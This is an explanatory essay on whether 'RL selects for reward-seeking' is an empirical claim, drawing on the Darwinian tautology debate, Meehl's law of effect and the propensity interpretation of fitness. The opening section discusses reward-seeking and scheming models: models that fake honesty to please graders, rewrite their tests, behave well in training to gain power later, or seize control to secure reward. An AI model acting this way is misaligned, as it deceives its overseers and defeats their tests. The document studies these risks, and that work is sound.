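# Is the Claim That Training Selects for Reward-Seeking Empirical or Empty?

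## Reinforcement learning and the claim that it selects for reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a computer program produces an output, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward outputs more likely. AI companies use this method in the later stages of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Writers on AI safety often say that it "selects for" models that pursue reward, meaning models that do whatever they predict will score well, even when their developers wanted something else.

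The phrase "selects for" comes from evolutionary biology, where critics complained that "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. Similarly, if training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and a reward-seeking model is just one that behaves in rewarded ways, then the claim that training selects for reward-seeking carries no information. Whether this complaint is fair depends on how the training works and on what "selects" means.

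### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective, which is to adjust the weights to maximise the sum, over all positions, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data. The introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that it also reproduces the misinformation and abuse in that data. Developers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token objective to a smaller set of instructions paired with good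 responses.

Up to this point the model has learned by imitating examples, which reinforcement learning does not require. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model receives a prompt and generates a response, a grader scores the response, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly based on the score. The altered model then receives more prompts, and the loop often continues for thousands of batches or more. The model being trained is called the policy because what matters here is how it maps situations to probabilities of actions.

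The grader can be a person, but more often it is an ordinary program or a reward model, a second network that has learned from thousands of ranked comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that sorts dates, and the grader runs a set of tests and returns 1 if the code passes them all and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight attempts, and three pass. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.375, from each attempt's reward, which gives 0.625 for each passing attempt and −0.375 for each failing one. It then changes the weights to make attempts like the passing ones more probable and attempts like the failing ones less probable. In this standard setup, the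 reward affects only the size and direction of the weight change, and the model never receives it as input.

### The policy-gradient update

The rule for that change, in its simplest form, is

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the prompt and y is the response sampled from the model. The policy gives y the probability π(y | x), and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The learning rate η scales the step, r is the reward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward in the batch. The update pushes the probability of y up when r is above b and down when r is below it.

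Subtracting the baseline b makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so crediting every response with the same extra amount produces pushes that cancel once each is weighted by how often the model samples that response. Commonly used algorithms keep this basic update and add refinements, such as a limit on the size of each step or a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

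A case with two actions shows what the rule does. Let the model respond to some prompt in only two ways, A and B. Let p be the probability of A, and let a single parameter θ set it through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that p climbs from near 0 to near 1 as θ increases. As θ rises, log p changes at the rate 1 − p, and log(1 − p), the logarithm of B's probability, changes at the rate −p. Leaving out the baseline, then, a sampled A moves θ by η(1 − p)r(A), and a sampled B moves it by −ηp·r(B). The model samples A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the average is

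expected change in θ = p · η(1 − p)r(A) − (1 − p) · ηp·r(B) = η · p(1 − p) · [r(A) − r(B)]

This is the smallest case of a rule that Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, analyses for any number of actions. Only the gap between the rewards counts; ten extra points for both responses would leave the expected update where it was. The factor p(1 − p) combines two opposing effects. As Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, points out, a rare response gets a large push when it occurs and a common one gets a small push. But a rare response seldom occurs. With r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, and with every change given as a multiple of η, the numbers come out like this:

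| p | Change in θ when the model samples A | Expected change in θ | Expected change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

If p is zero, nothing happens at all, however large the reward for A would have been.

The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the replicator equation, the standard model of competition between types in a population. There, a type with share p and one rival grows at the rate p(1 − p) times its fitness advantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents replicator dynamics as the limit of certain standard learning rules as their steps shrink towards zero, citing a theorem that Börgers and Sarin published in 1997. So "selects" is more than a loose metaphor. The match is imperfect for the rule above, which applies p(1 − p) to θ rather than to the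 probability. Converting the change in θ to a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, which is why the last column of the table is so small at p = 0.01. A rare behaviour therefore spreads through such a policy more slowly than a rare type with the same advantage spreads through a replicator population.

### Three claims in one word

The two-action case has one prompt and one parameter. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes passing code more likely on one task also changes what the model does on tasks that nobody graded. The formula alone does not settle how. Talk of selection tends to pass over this gap, because it covers three claims of increasing strength:

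1. Rewarded behaviour becomes more probable (the behaviour claim).
2. Dispositions that produce rewarded behaviour gain influence over what the model does (the disposition claim).
3. Training yields models that pursue reward as such (the reward-seeking claim).

The behaviour claim is about the model's outputs in the situations that training covers, and the two-action formula is an idealised version of it. The disposition claim is about whatever in the model produces those outputs. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and it extends beyond the training prompts because those conditions may occur elsewhere. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) bases a general account of AI motivation on a disposition claim.

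Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, state the disposition claim precisely enough to calculate with. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and let training adjust only the mixture weights. The gradient for a policy with weight w and expected reward r is then w(r − r̄), where r̄ is the mixture's average reward. With two policies this reduces to p(1 − p) times the reward gap, which is the formula above applied to policies instead of single responses. They prove that the weight of every policy below the maximum reward shrinks to zero. Among policies that tie for the maximum, the one that started with the most weight grows relative to the others.

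They also ran the experiment. First they fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, picked at random. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels. Then they applied reinforcement learning on label-A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, where it now refused as Alice does, although this stage of training included no label-B prompts. Because the researchers had trained both characters into the model beforehand, the result shows that reinforcement learning can select between existing dispositions. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary model contains such clearly separate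 dispositions.

The reward-seeking claim goes further because it specifies which disposition training favors. A reward-seeking model chooses actions because of what it believes the grader rewards. Suppose one coding model tries to write the program its user needs, a second tries to make the tests pass, and a third tries to do whatever the grader will score highly. If the tests are good, all three write the same code and get the same reward. Then r − r̄ is zero for each, so the mixture formula gives no reason to expect the third model over the others unless it started with more weight. Expecting reward-seeking therefore requires an additional premise.

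In *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that training pushes capable models towards seeking reinforcement. If a model is trying to do anything else, it will sometimes score lower in training than it would have by focusing on reinforcement, and each such moment pushes it towards that focus. Kokotajlo lists several replies. These conflicts may never arise, if grading is accurate or if some simpler goal tracks reward perfectly during training. They may be too rare to matter in a finite training run. Most humans also learn by reinforcement, yet are not obsessed with it. A watchful developer could set traps that would expose the motive. And in situations unlike training, reward no longer constrains what the model does, so its behaviour there depends on which goals the network learns most easily. The first two replies seem the most damaging,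 because the argument depends on these conflicts, and whether they occur is a question about particular training runs. Kokotajlo put the chance that reinforcement would be a prominent goal of the scenario's advanced AI at 50%, while two colleagues put it at 5% and 20%.

Others expect reward-seeking for a different reason. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it a natural hypothesis because "score well" is one simple goal that works in every training environment without requiring a further aim. It also calls the outcome "far from certain". *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of Kokotajlo's forecast, lists the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike as possible champions of the hypothesis, with a question mark after each name.

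The best-known denial is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which rejects the step from "training selects for reward" to "the trained model pursues reward". Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) makes the same point with dogs. On the usual picture, a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for sitting, and the dog comes to want biscuits. Ringer argues that reinforcement learning is more like breeding from the dogs that sit, where no dog ever gets a biscuit. This refutes the idea that a model must want reward because it has received it. But it doesn't follow that a model that never sees the reward can't learn to seek it. A pretrained model has read a great deal about how developers train and grade AI systems, and it can form beliefs about a grader whose scores it never observes.

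The dispute matters because, as the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a reward-seeking model may do well on a safety test for honesty because it infers that the grader rewards honesty, so a good score doesn't distinguish it from an honest model. Training against its lapses may only teach it more about what graders reward.

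Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers such models safer than schemers, which behave well in training in order to gain power later for some long-term goal. A reward-seeker's wants are often cheap to satisfy, and separate copies care about separate rewards. The same analysis still expects serious harm by several routes:

- the models produce safety research that looks sound only where somebody can check it;
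- their motives change in the course of deployment;
- outsiders offer them rewards and so gain a hold over them;
- once capable enough, they seize control to secure the reward they want.

### Three ways to be empty

The charge that a claim is empty can mean at least three different things, and an answer to one may leave the others standing.

Behaviourist psychologists define a reinforcer as whatever makes the behaviour before it more frequent, so "reinforced behaviour becomes more frequent" is true by definition and needs no experiment to confirm it. But if reward means the number that scores an output and scales the update, rewarded behaviour can become rarer, as it would if an engineer got a sign wrong in the code. Likewise, "training selects for reward-seekers" is true by definition if and only if "reward-seeker" means any model that training favours.

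A claim can be circular as an explanation even if it could have been false. This happens when the only evidence for the explanation is the thing it is supposed to explain. If someone says the Alice character took over because it was fitter, and their only evidence that it was fitter is that it took over, their explanation is circular. The claim that Alice was fitter could have been tested independently by measuring how often each character answered label-A questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, and using that to predict which would take over. The same problem arises when someone says a model cheated on its tests because it seeks reward, but has no evidence of that motive apart from the cheating.

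Finally, a claim may be compatible with every observation even if it is neither true by definition nor circular. Someone who believes that a model seeks reward can explain cheating by saying that the model wants the reward, and good behaviour by saying that it wants the approval of a grader who might be watching. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a proposed experiment, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training process, inside an isolated container, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept. But the paper acknowledges that the model may well not believe the offer, in which case a refusal is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Defenders of the hypothesis can avoid this problem by naming a test beforehand in which motives that produced the same behaviour in training predict different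 behaviour, and by saying which result they would accept as evidence against them.

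## The charge that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology

In 1859 Charles Darwin proposed that species change because some variants do better than others in their surroundings and pass on the traits that helped them. He named the process natural selection, by analogy with breeders who choose which pigeons mate. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the theory independently, disliked the name because it implied that something was doing the selecting. *A Good Tautology is Hard to Find* (Wilkins, 1997) recounts that Wallace urged Darwin to use the philosopher Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead.

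A tautology is a statement that is true because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried". Whether Spencer's phrase is a tautology depends on what "fittest" means. Wilkins says that Darwin meant the organisms whose adaptations made them likely to survive, and such organisms can still die. The charge of tautology took hold a century later, after biologists had begun to define fitness by counting offspring.

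### How a definition emptied the phrase

The 1958 edition of *Principles of Genetics*, a textbook by Edmund Sinnott, L. C. Dunn and Theodosius Dobzhansky, defined "fittest" as nothing more than "the producer of the greatest number of children and grandchildren". *The tautology problem* (2009), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, says the charge apparently began with this definition, although the textbook was not criticising Darwin. Nazis and others had taken "fittest" to imply moral superiority, and defining it by number of descendants excluded that reading. The definition also suited mathematical genetics, where fitness was just a variable in the equations.

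But consider what it does to the central claim:

1. The fittest organisms leave the most descendants.
2. "The fittest organisms" means "the organisms that leave the most descendants".
3. So the organisms that leave the most descendants leave the most descendants.

No observation could count against the third line. The geneticist I. Michael Lerner accepted this in 1959, writing that the link between fitness and number of offspring is "merely a definition". He added that anyone who explains an evolutionary change by saying that the fittest have the most offspring is arguing in a circle. For example, someone might say that one variety replaced another because it was fitter. If "fitter" means only that it left more descendants, this repeats the fact to be explained.

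Philosophers soon turned this into an objection. *Dogma and Doubt* (Brady 1982) lists ten works from 1962 to 1976 that considered whether the theory is a tautology. In one of them, J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1963 that we can safely announce that the fittest survive even in the Andromeda nebula, but only because we have to define "fittest" in terms of survival. In 1965, A. R. Manser objected that biologists do not define the theory's terms independently of one another and that the theory makes no predictions. He directed both objections at what was then the best-known case of natural selection in action.

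### The peppered moth

Peppered moths in Britain were mostly pale and speckled until the nineteenth century, when a dark form spread through the industrial districts. The usual explanation was that soot had blackened the trees, so birds could see pale moths more easily than dark ones. In 1953 the biologist Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths of both forms in a polluted wood near Birmingham and recaptured 27.5% of the dark ones and 13% of the pale ones. Two years later, in an unpolluted wood in Dorset, Kettlewell recaptured 6.3% of the dark moths and 12.5% of the pale ones.

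Manser objected that the story only looks like an explanation, because saying that dark moths were better adapted to sooty woods just repeats that more of them survived there.

The charge is fair against the claim that "the dark moths spread because they were fitter" if "fitter" means leaving more descendants. But "the dark moths spread because birds overlooked them on sooty bark" is a different claim. An observer can judge how visible a moth is on a tree trunk without knowing whether it survived, as Kettlewell did. Birds might have eaten both forms equally, or more of the dark ones in Birmingham. The camouflage explanation also implied that dark moths would lose their advantage if the trees became cleaner. Britain began to cut smoke pollution in the 1950s, and the dark form has since become rare.

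The ecologist Robert Peters made the tautology charge against evolutionary theory in 1976 and returned to it in 1978, in a passage quoted by a reader beneath *Tautology 3* (2009), another post on Evolving Thoughts. Peters agreed that specific theories can make predictions when they define fitness independently, for instance as the capacity to burrow. But refuting such a theory does not refute the general principle. If Kettlewell's birds had eaten both forms equally, biologists would have given up on camouflage and looked for some other advantage, such as hardier caterpillars, rather than concluding that the less fit had survived. The experiment tested a claim about camouflage, so a defender of the general theory still has to say what, if anything, would count against that theory.

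### Popper and Bethell

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for arguing that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, called natural selection a "metaphysical research programme" in 1974. He meant that it guides scientists towards certain problems and kinds of solution but is itself very hard to test. Dolbeault (2024) stresses in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* that Popper did not mean this as an insult. Popper preferred Darwin's theory to all its rivals, credited it with helping to explain how bacteria adapt to penicillin, and never doubted that species had evolved.

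Popper's main argument was that Darwinian theory doesn't predict the great variety of life, although it seems to. If explorers found that life on Mars consisted of exactly three species of bacteria, a Darwinian would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and would say the same about one species, or none. Popper allowed that the theory predicts gradual evolution, but several of its rivals can predict that too. To avoid the problem, biologists would have to measure how well adapted a species is without looking at whether it survived. Popper thought this so difficult that they are tempted to use survival itself as the measure, and he called the theory "almost tautological".

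The philosopher David Hull objected that a theory either is a tautology or isn't. Dolbeault reads the phrase more charitably, as saying that the theory has content but tends to function as a tautology because there is no real test of adaptation. On this reading, the problem is how people use the theory, and claims about other things that get selected could have the same problem.

The journalist Tom Bethell brought the charge to a wide audience in *Harper's* magazine in February 1976. He started from Darwin's analogy with pigeon breeding. A breeder knows which traits are desirable before breeding begins, so "the best birds survive" is informative, but nature has no such standard set in advance. Bethell claimed that later biologists saw that the analogy failed and redefined fitness as mere survival, without noticing that this made the theory empty.

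### The first replies

Some defenders of the theory pointed to its predictions. Mary Williams, who had written out the theory as a set of axioms in 1970, published several falsifiable predictions in 1973, along with the evidence that biologists had used to test them. Michael Ruse argued in 1977 that Popper's criticism rested on ignorance of current biology.

Not every prediction helps. Wilkins says that Darwinian theory rules out new species without ancestors, for example, but that tests whether species descend from one another, which Popper never disputed. The better cases combine selection with genetics. Take a gene with two versions, A and S. People with two copies of S have sickle-cell disease, while people with one copy have some protection against malaria. Set the fitness of people with one copy of each version at 1, of people with two As at 1 − s, and of people with two Ss at 1 − t.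 If q is the share of S in the population, then the two versions do equally well on average, and q stops changing, when

(1 − q)(1 − s) + q = (1 − q) + q(1 − t), which gives q = s/(s + t)

If malaria reduces the number of offspring of people with two As by a tenth (s = 0.1) and the untreated disease is always fatal before adulthood (t = 1), S should settle at about 9%. Without malaria, s is zero and S should slowly disappear. A researcher can estimate s and t from survival in one generation and predict the frequency of S many generations later. That prediction can be wrong even if "fitness" here means only a count of survivors, so the textbook definition does not make the whole theory empty.

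It is still a prediction about one gene. The formula itself is just algebra, so the evidence tests only whether a population meets the formula's conditions. Dolbeault concludes that the tests proposed in the literature do not fix the defects Popper found.

In October 1976, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered Bethell in *Darwin's Untimely Burial* by defending the analogy with breeding. Gould argued that when the environment changes, some traits are better designed for the new conditions, and an engineer could in principle identify them before seeing which animals survive. The woolly mammoth, for example, evolved its shaggy coat after the climate turned cold. On this view, survival is the expected result of good design rather than its definition. Gould conceded that Bethell was right about much of the mathematical work, in which fitness means only the relative success of hypothetical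 genes.

Gould also showed that serious scientists had denied that the well designed survive. The American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt believed that lineages age as individuals do, and that in an old lineage the best-designed members die while deformed ones take over. Others thought that an evolutionary trend, once started, could continue until it killed the species, and blamed the extinction of the Irish elk on an unstoppable trend towards larger antlers. These theories were wrong but not self-contradictory, as they would have been if "the fittest survive" were true by definition.

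Gould's criterion is difficult to apply in general. The entry *Fitness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers a similar proposal, that the fitter organism is the one whose traits better solve the "design problems" its environment sets. There may be too many such problems to count, and no common scale for adding up the solutions. If we say that a problem matters only so far as it affects the number of descendants, we are again defining fitness by the number of descendants. Gould's reply therefore works well for particular traits, such as a moth's colour or a mammoth's coat, but poorly as a general definition of fitness. Many philosophers came to prefer defining fitness as a probabilistic tendency to leave descendants rather than as the number actually left.

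Defenders of Darwin often cite Popper's 1978 retraction, in which he said that natural selection could be put in a testable form. But this form left out sexual selection, the competition for mates that produces ornaments such as the peacock's tail, and Popper held that such ornaments refuted it. With sexual selection included, the theory was as hard to test as before. Dolbeault therefore thinks that Popper's view barely changed, and *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) likewise concludes that the substance of his original claim survived the retraction.

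### The law of effect

Psychologists had much the same argument a generation earlier about a principle closer to machine training. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if it led to satisfaction, and less likely if it led to discomfort. Postman (1947) writes in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* that the law owed something to evolutionary thinking. An animal produces many responses, and something has to select the useful ones.

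Thorndike wanted to avoid talk of private feelings, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Postman warned that a critic could reduce the result to "the animal does what it does because it does it". In practice, Postman argued, experimenters could usually tell whether something was satisfying only by seeing whether animals learned from it, so they could not use its being satisfying to explain the learning. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner went further and defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen behaviour. He saw nothing circular in this, because only some stimuli turn out to have that power.

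In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1950) agreed with Skinner but thought the worry deserved a fuller answer. Skinner's definition doesn't use the word it defines, because we can tell that a response has become more frequent without knowing anything about reinforcers. But something always happens after a response, even if it is only the sensation of having moved. Whenever a response becomes more frequent, a psychologist can therefore call whatever came next the reinforcer, which seems to make the law impossible to disprove.

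Meehl's solution begins with a Martian, who has never felt a need, watching a rat run through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. When it turns right, it twists its body to the right, ends up nearer a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, enters a box with knots in the wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time. Changing the wall, the direction or the box makes no difference, but without the seeds the rat develops no preference. The seeds also have no effect if the rat has just eaten. At this stage the Martian knows only that sunflower seeds make hungry rats more likely to turn right in this maze. Meehl calls the seeds a situational reinforcer.

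Next the Martian tries the seeds on other responses, and finds that they also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. A reinforcer that can strengthen any response the animal is able to learn is "trans-situational". Meehl's Weak Law of Effect states that all reinforcers are trans-situational. This does not follow from Skinner's definition, which requires only that a stimulus strengthen some response somewhere. Meehl says the law would be refuted by a stimulus that strengthens one response but fails to strengthen another that the animal has already shown it can learn.

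Without the words "already shown", a psychologist could dismiss every failure by declaring the response unlearnable. In the 1970s Sara Shettleworth gave hungry hamsters food for performing various natural actions. They dug and reared up much more often, but food had little effect on how often they washed their faces. This refutes the Weak Law only if hamsters can learn to wash their faces more often for some other reward, which a further experiment could test. A few such exceptions would not have alarmed Meehl, since psychologists could describe them and look for a pattern.

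Meehl also formulated a Strong Law, under which all learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer. It underlies the statement "he learned because he was reinforced", which critics translated as "he learned because he learned". Meehl thought the translation unfair. The statement means that the learner received something known to strengthen behaviour in that species, and that he would not have learned without it. Either part could be false. Meehl compared it to saying that a patient fell ill because of the tuberculosis bacillus. The explanation leaves out details of the mechanism, but it is neither empty nor trivial.

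Reinforcement learning in computers takes its name from this branch of psychology, and its claims can become tautologies in the same way. If "reinforced" means only that a disposition became stronger, then "training strengthens the dispositions it reinforces" is equivalent to "training strengthens the dispositions it strengthens".

Developers have one advantage over the Martian. They chose the reward, so they don't need experiments to identify it. They still have to discover which disposition the reward strengthened, and here Meehl's method applies. Suppose a coding model passes its tests by rewriting them, and an engineer thinks it has acquired a general tendency to do this whenever it can. The engineer can then predict that it will rewrite the tests on an unfamiliar kind of task where the test files are editable. If the model leaves those files alone, although it has shown elsewhere that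 it can edit such files, the engineer was wrong about the disposition.

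## Fitness as a propensity, and what that leaves unsettled

The tautology charge relies on defining fitness as the number of descendants an organism actually leaves. Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, published versions of a different definition, in which fitness is a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring. The idea is still known by the title of Mills and Beatty's paper, *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*. An organism has this disposition because of its physical traits and its surroundings, but a fit organism may by chance leave few or no offspring.

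### The twins and the lightning

Mills and Beatty borrowed an example that Michael Scriven published in 1959. Two identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one. The other goes on to have offspring. Mills and Beatty concluded that the twins were equally fit and that one was unlucky, since they were physically identical and faced the same dangers. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, the survivor would count as fitter, even though nothing about the survivor explains why it did better.

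They compared fitness to solubility. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, because "soluble" describes what it would do in water, and a chemist can trace this disposition to the crystal's structure. Similarly, an organism can be fit even if it dies without offspring. Unlike salt, which reliably dissolves in enough water, a fit organism only has some probability of reproducing.

Under this definition, "the fitter organism left more offspring" is informative, because the fitter organism might have left fewer. But it may not explain much. *Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense" and at best points to an explanation. That seems right, but pointing to an explanation is still useful. Anyone who says that dark moths spread because they were fitter is denying that they spread by luck and claiming that some trait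 of theirs helped. This explains little until somebody identifies the trait.

To calculate with fitness, biologists need a number. Mills and Beatty used the expected number of offspring: multiply each number of offspring the organism might have by its probability, then add up the results. Organisms with very different prospects can have the same expectation:

| Possible numbers of offspring | Calculation | Expected number | Variance |
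|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 1 × 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 or 6, equally likely | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 | 5 | 25 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the expected number of offspring. An organism that will have either none or ten can have an expected number of 5, even though it cannot have exactly five. All three organisms have a fitness of 5 by Mills and Beatty's measure.

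Biologists are usually less interested in one moth than in dark moths as a type. Mills and Beatty defined the fitness of a type as the average fitness of its members. If three dark moths are expected to leave 6, 5 and 1 offspring, and three pale ones 4, 3 and 2, the dark type is fitter, with an average of 4 against 3, even though the least fit moth is dark. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, argues that the theory of natural selection is fundamentally about the fitness of traits, and that it does not settle whether Scriven's twins were equally fit. If so, the example still illustrates the difference between ability and luck, but biologists don't need to decide whether the twins were equally fit.

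A propensity is useful only if someone can estimate it without waiting for the outcome it should explain. Biologists can sometimes do this with optimality models. For example, if a bird feeds its chicks from a limited supply of food, each chick gets less when the bird lays more eggs. Suppose that measurements of the food supply and of the chicks' needs imply that a chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − n/10. The expected number of survivors is then n(1 − n/10), which is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five, 2.4 for six and 1.6 for eight. Biologists can use this model to rank birds that lay five eggs above birds that lay eight before anyone has counted the surviving chicks. The model could be wrong, for example if parents with larger broods work harder and bring more food.

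### Where expected offspring fails

Expected offspring turns out to be a poor measure in several kinds of case. Brandon gave a simple one in 1990. Organisms of type a have two offspring every year, while those of type b have one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. Start with one organism of each type, and let each generation die after reproducing. After ten years there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants of a and 3⁵ = 243 of b. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 512 for a, which is the total after nine years.)

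This is because population growth multiplies. Type b grows by a factor of 1 × 3 = 3 every two years and type a by 2 × 2 = 4. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same total growth, which for b is √3, or about 1.73. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, gives a more extreme example, in which a population of ten has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. Its expected size grows by half each year and is 33.75 after three years. But the probability that it has died out by then is 7/8, and the average comes entirely from the 1/8 chance that it has reached 270.

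Variation within a single generation matters too, though less. Sober imagines four cows in the four corners of a large pasture. Two of them always have two calves. Each of the other two tosses a coin and has either one calf or three. The expected number of calves is the same for all four cows. In the next generation there will be four calves of the steady type and two, four, four or six of the gambling type, with equal probability. The expected share of the steady type is therefore

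¼ (4/6 + 4/8 + 4/8 + 4/10) ≈ 0.52

which is slightly more than the half it started with. If there were 100 steady cows and two gamblers, the gamblers' expected share would hardly move. The cows never meet, so the size of the herd has no effect on how any of them breeds, and yet it affects how well gambling pays. A measure of fitness that considers only an individual's own prospects will miss this.

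Counting only one generation causes further problems. Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, discuss a mutation in fruit flies that leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes all of them sterile. Counting grandoffspring would deal with that mutation, but others cause sterility only after dozens of generations. The timing of reproduction also matters. If two organisms each have two offspring and then die, one at age one and the other at age two, and their descendants do the same, then after ten years the early breeder has 1,024 descendants and the late breeder has 32.

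The balance of sons and daughters is a more familiar example. Suppose that in a population with twice as many females as males, one mother has five sons and five daughters, and another has ten daughters. A count of offspring would rate the two mothers equal, but the first can expect more grandoffspring. Every animal born has one father and one mother, so the average male must have twice as many offspring as the average female, say six against three. The first mother can then expect 5 × 6 + 5 × 3 = 45 grandoffspring, and the second only 30. The biologist R. A. Fisher used this kind of reasoning in 1930 to explain why most species produce the sexes in about equal numbers.

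### A correction term and a long-run formula

Brandon responded to the problem of variance by adding a correction. In the 1990 version, the fitness of an organism O in an environment E is

A*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

The sum is the expected number of offspring, with each possible number Qᵢ weighted by its probability. The term f is a function of the environment and the variance σ², and Brandon left its exact form to be worked out from the details of each case. For variation between generations, f might be about half the variance, at least when the average is close to one. For variation within a generation, f is the variance divided by the population size in a model by the geneticist John Gillespie. In some circumstances f should be negative, because natural selection can favour higher variance when average fitness is low.

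The formula is therefore a template for many definitions. The Stanford entry argues that nobody could complete it, because organisms evolve strategies against one another's strategies, and each new strategy may require a further term. The open term can also make claims about fitness untestable, because a biologist who chooses f after seeing which type spread can always choose one that makes that type the fitter. This problem does not arise if the biologist fixes f beforehand, using independent knowledge of the population.

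Pence and Ramsey tried to replace the template with a single formula. They consider every possible line of descent ω that an organism might start, the probability Pr(ω) of each, and its size φ(ω, t) after a time t. Fitness is then

F = exp( lim t→∞ (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, t) dω )

F is the organism's long-run growth factor per unit of time. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the size of each possible line, average over all the lines, divide by the time elapsed, let that time go to infinity, and undo the logarithm. For Brandon's type a, the size after t years is 2ᵗ. Its logarithm is t ln 2, dividing by t leaves ln 2, and undoing the logarithm gives an F of 2. For type b, F is √3. A fly whose offspring are all sterile has an F of zero, and an early breeder has a higher F than a late one, as it should.

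But the formula needs strong assumptions. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of dying childless would make F zero. To avoid this, Pence and Ramsey assume that some chance of survival always remains. They admit that this is biologically unrealistic, and suggest treating a line as extinct once it falls below some small size. They also assume that crowding has no effect on selection and that the population doesn't fluctuate chaotically, though they point to more elaborate mathematics that can relax both assumptions. The formula also gives Sober's steady and gambling cows the same score of 2, because the gambles average out in a large line of descendants, so it misses the gamblers' slight disadvantage while the herd is small.

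None of this refutes the idea that fitness is a propensity because, as Pence and Ramsey stress, the counterexamples count only against particular ways of quantifying it. Mayne, in *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, keeps the core idea that fitness is an objectively probabilistic causal disposition towards reproductive success, and accepts that the right measure may vary from case to case. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a definition of fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce, with the environment, population and number of generations left to be specified.

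It is easy to forget that a comparison of fitness can depend on the number of generations. One trait can do better than another over the next ten generations and worse over the next hundred. Sober compares two babies, one more likely to reach age 20 and the other more likely to reach 60. Both statements can be true, so there is no need to decide which baby is "really" healthier. But someone who predicts success over ten generations and then cites the result after a hundred has changed the claim.

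### Waters's objection

Defining fitness as a propensity removes the circular explanation, but it does not show that the principle of natural selection is testable. Kenneth Waters objected in 1986 that Mills and Beatty had dealt with the charge of circularity but not with the critics' chief complaint, that the principle is either a tautology or untestable. According to the principle, if x is fitter than y, then x will probably leave more descendants than y. If we substitute Mills and Beatty's definition for "fitter", the principle becomes: if x has a propensity to leave more descendants than y, then x will probably leave more descendants than y.

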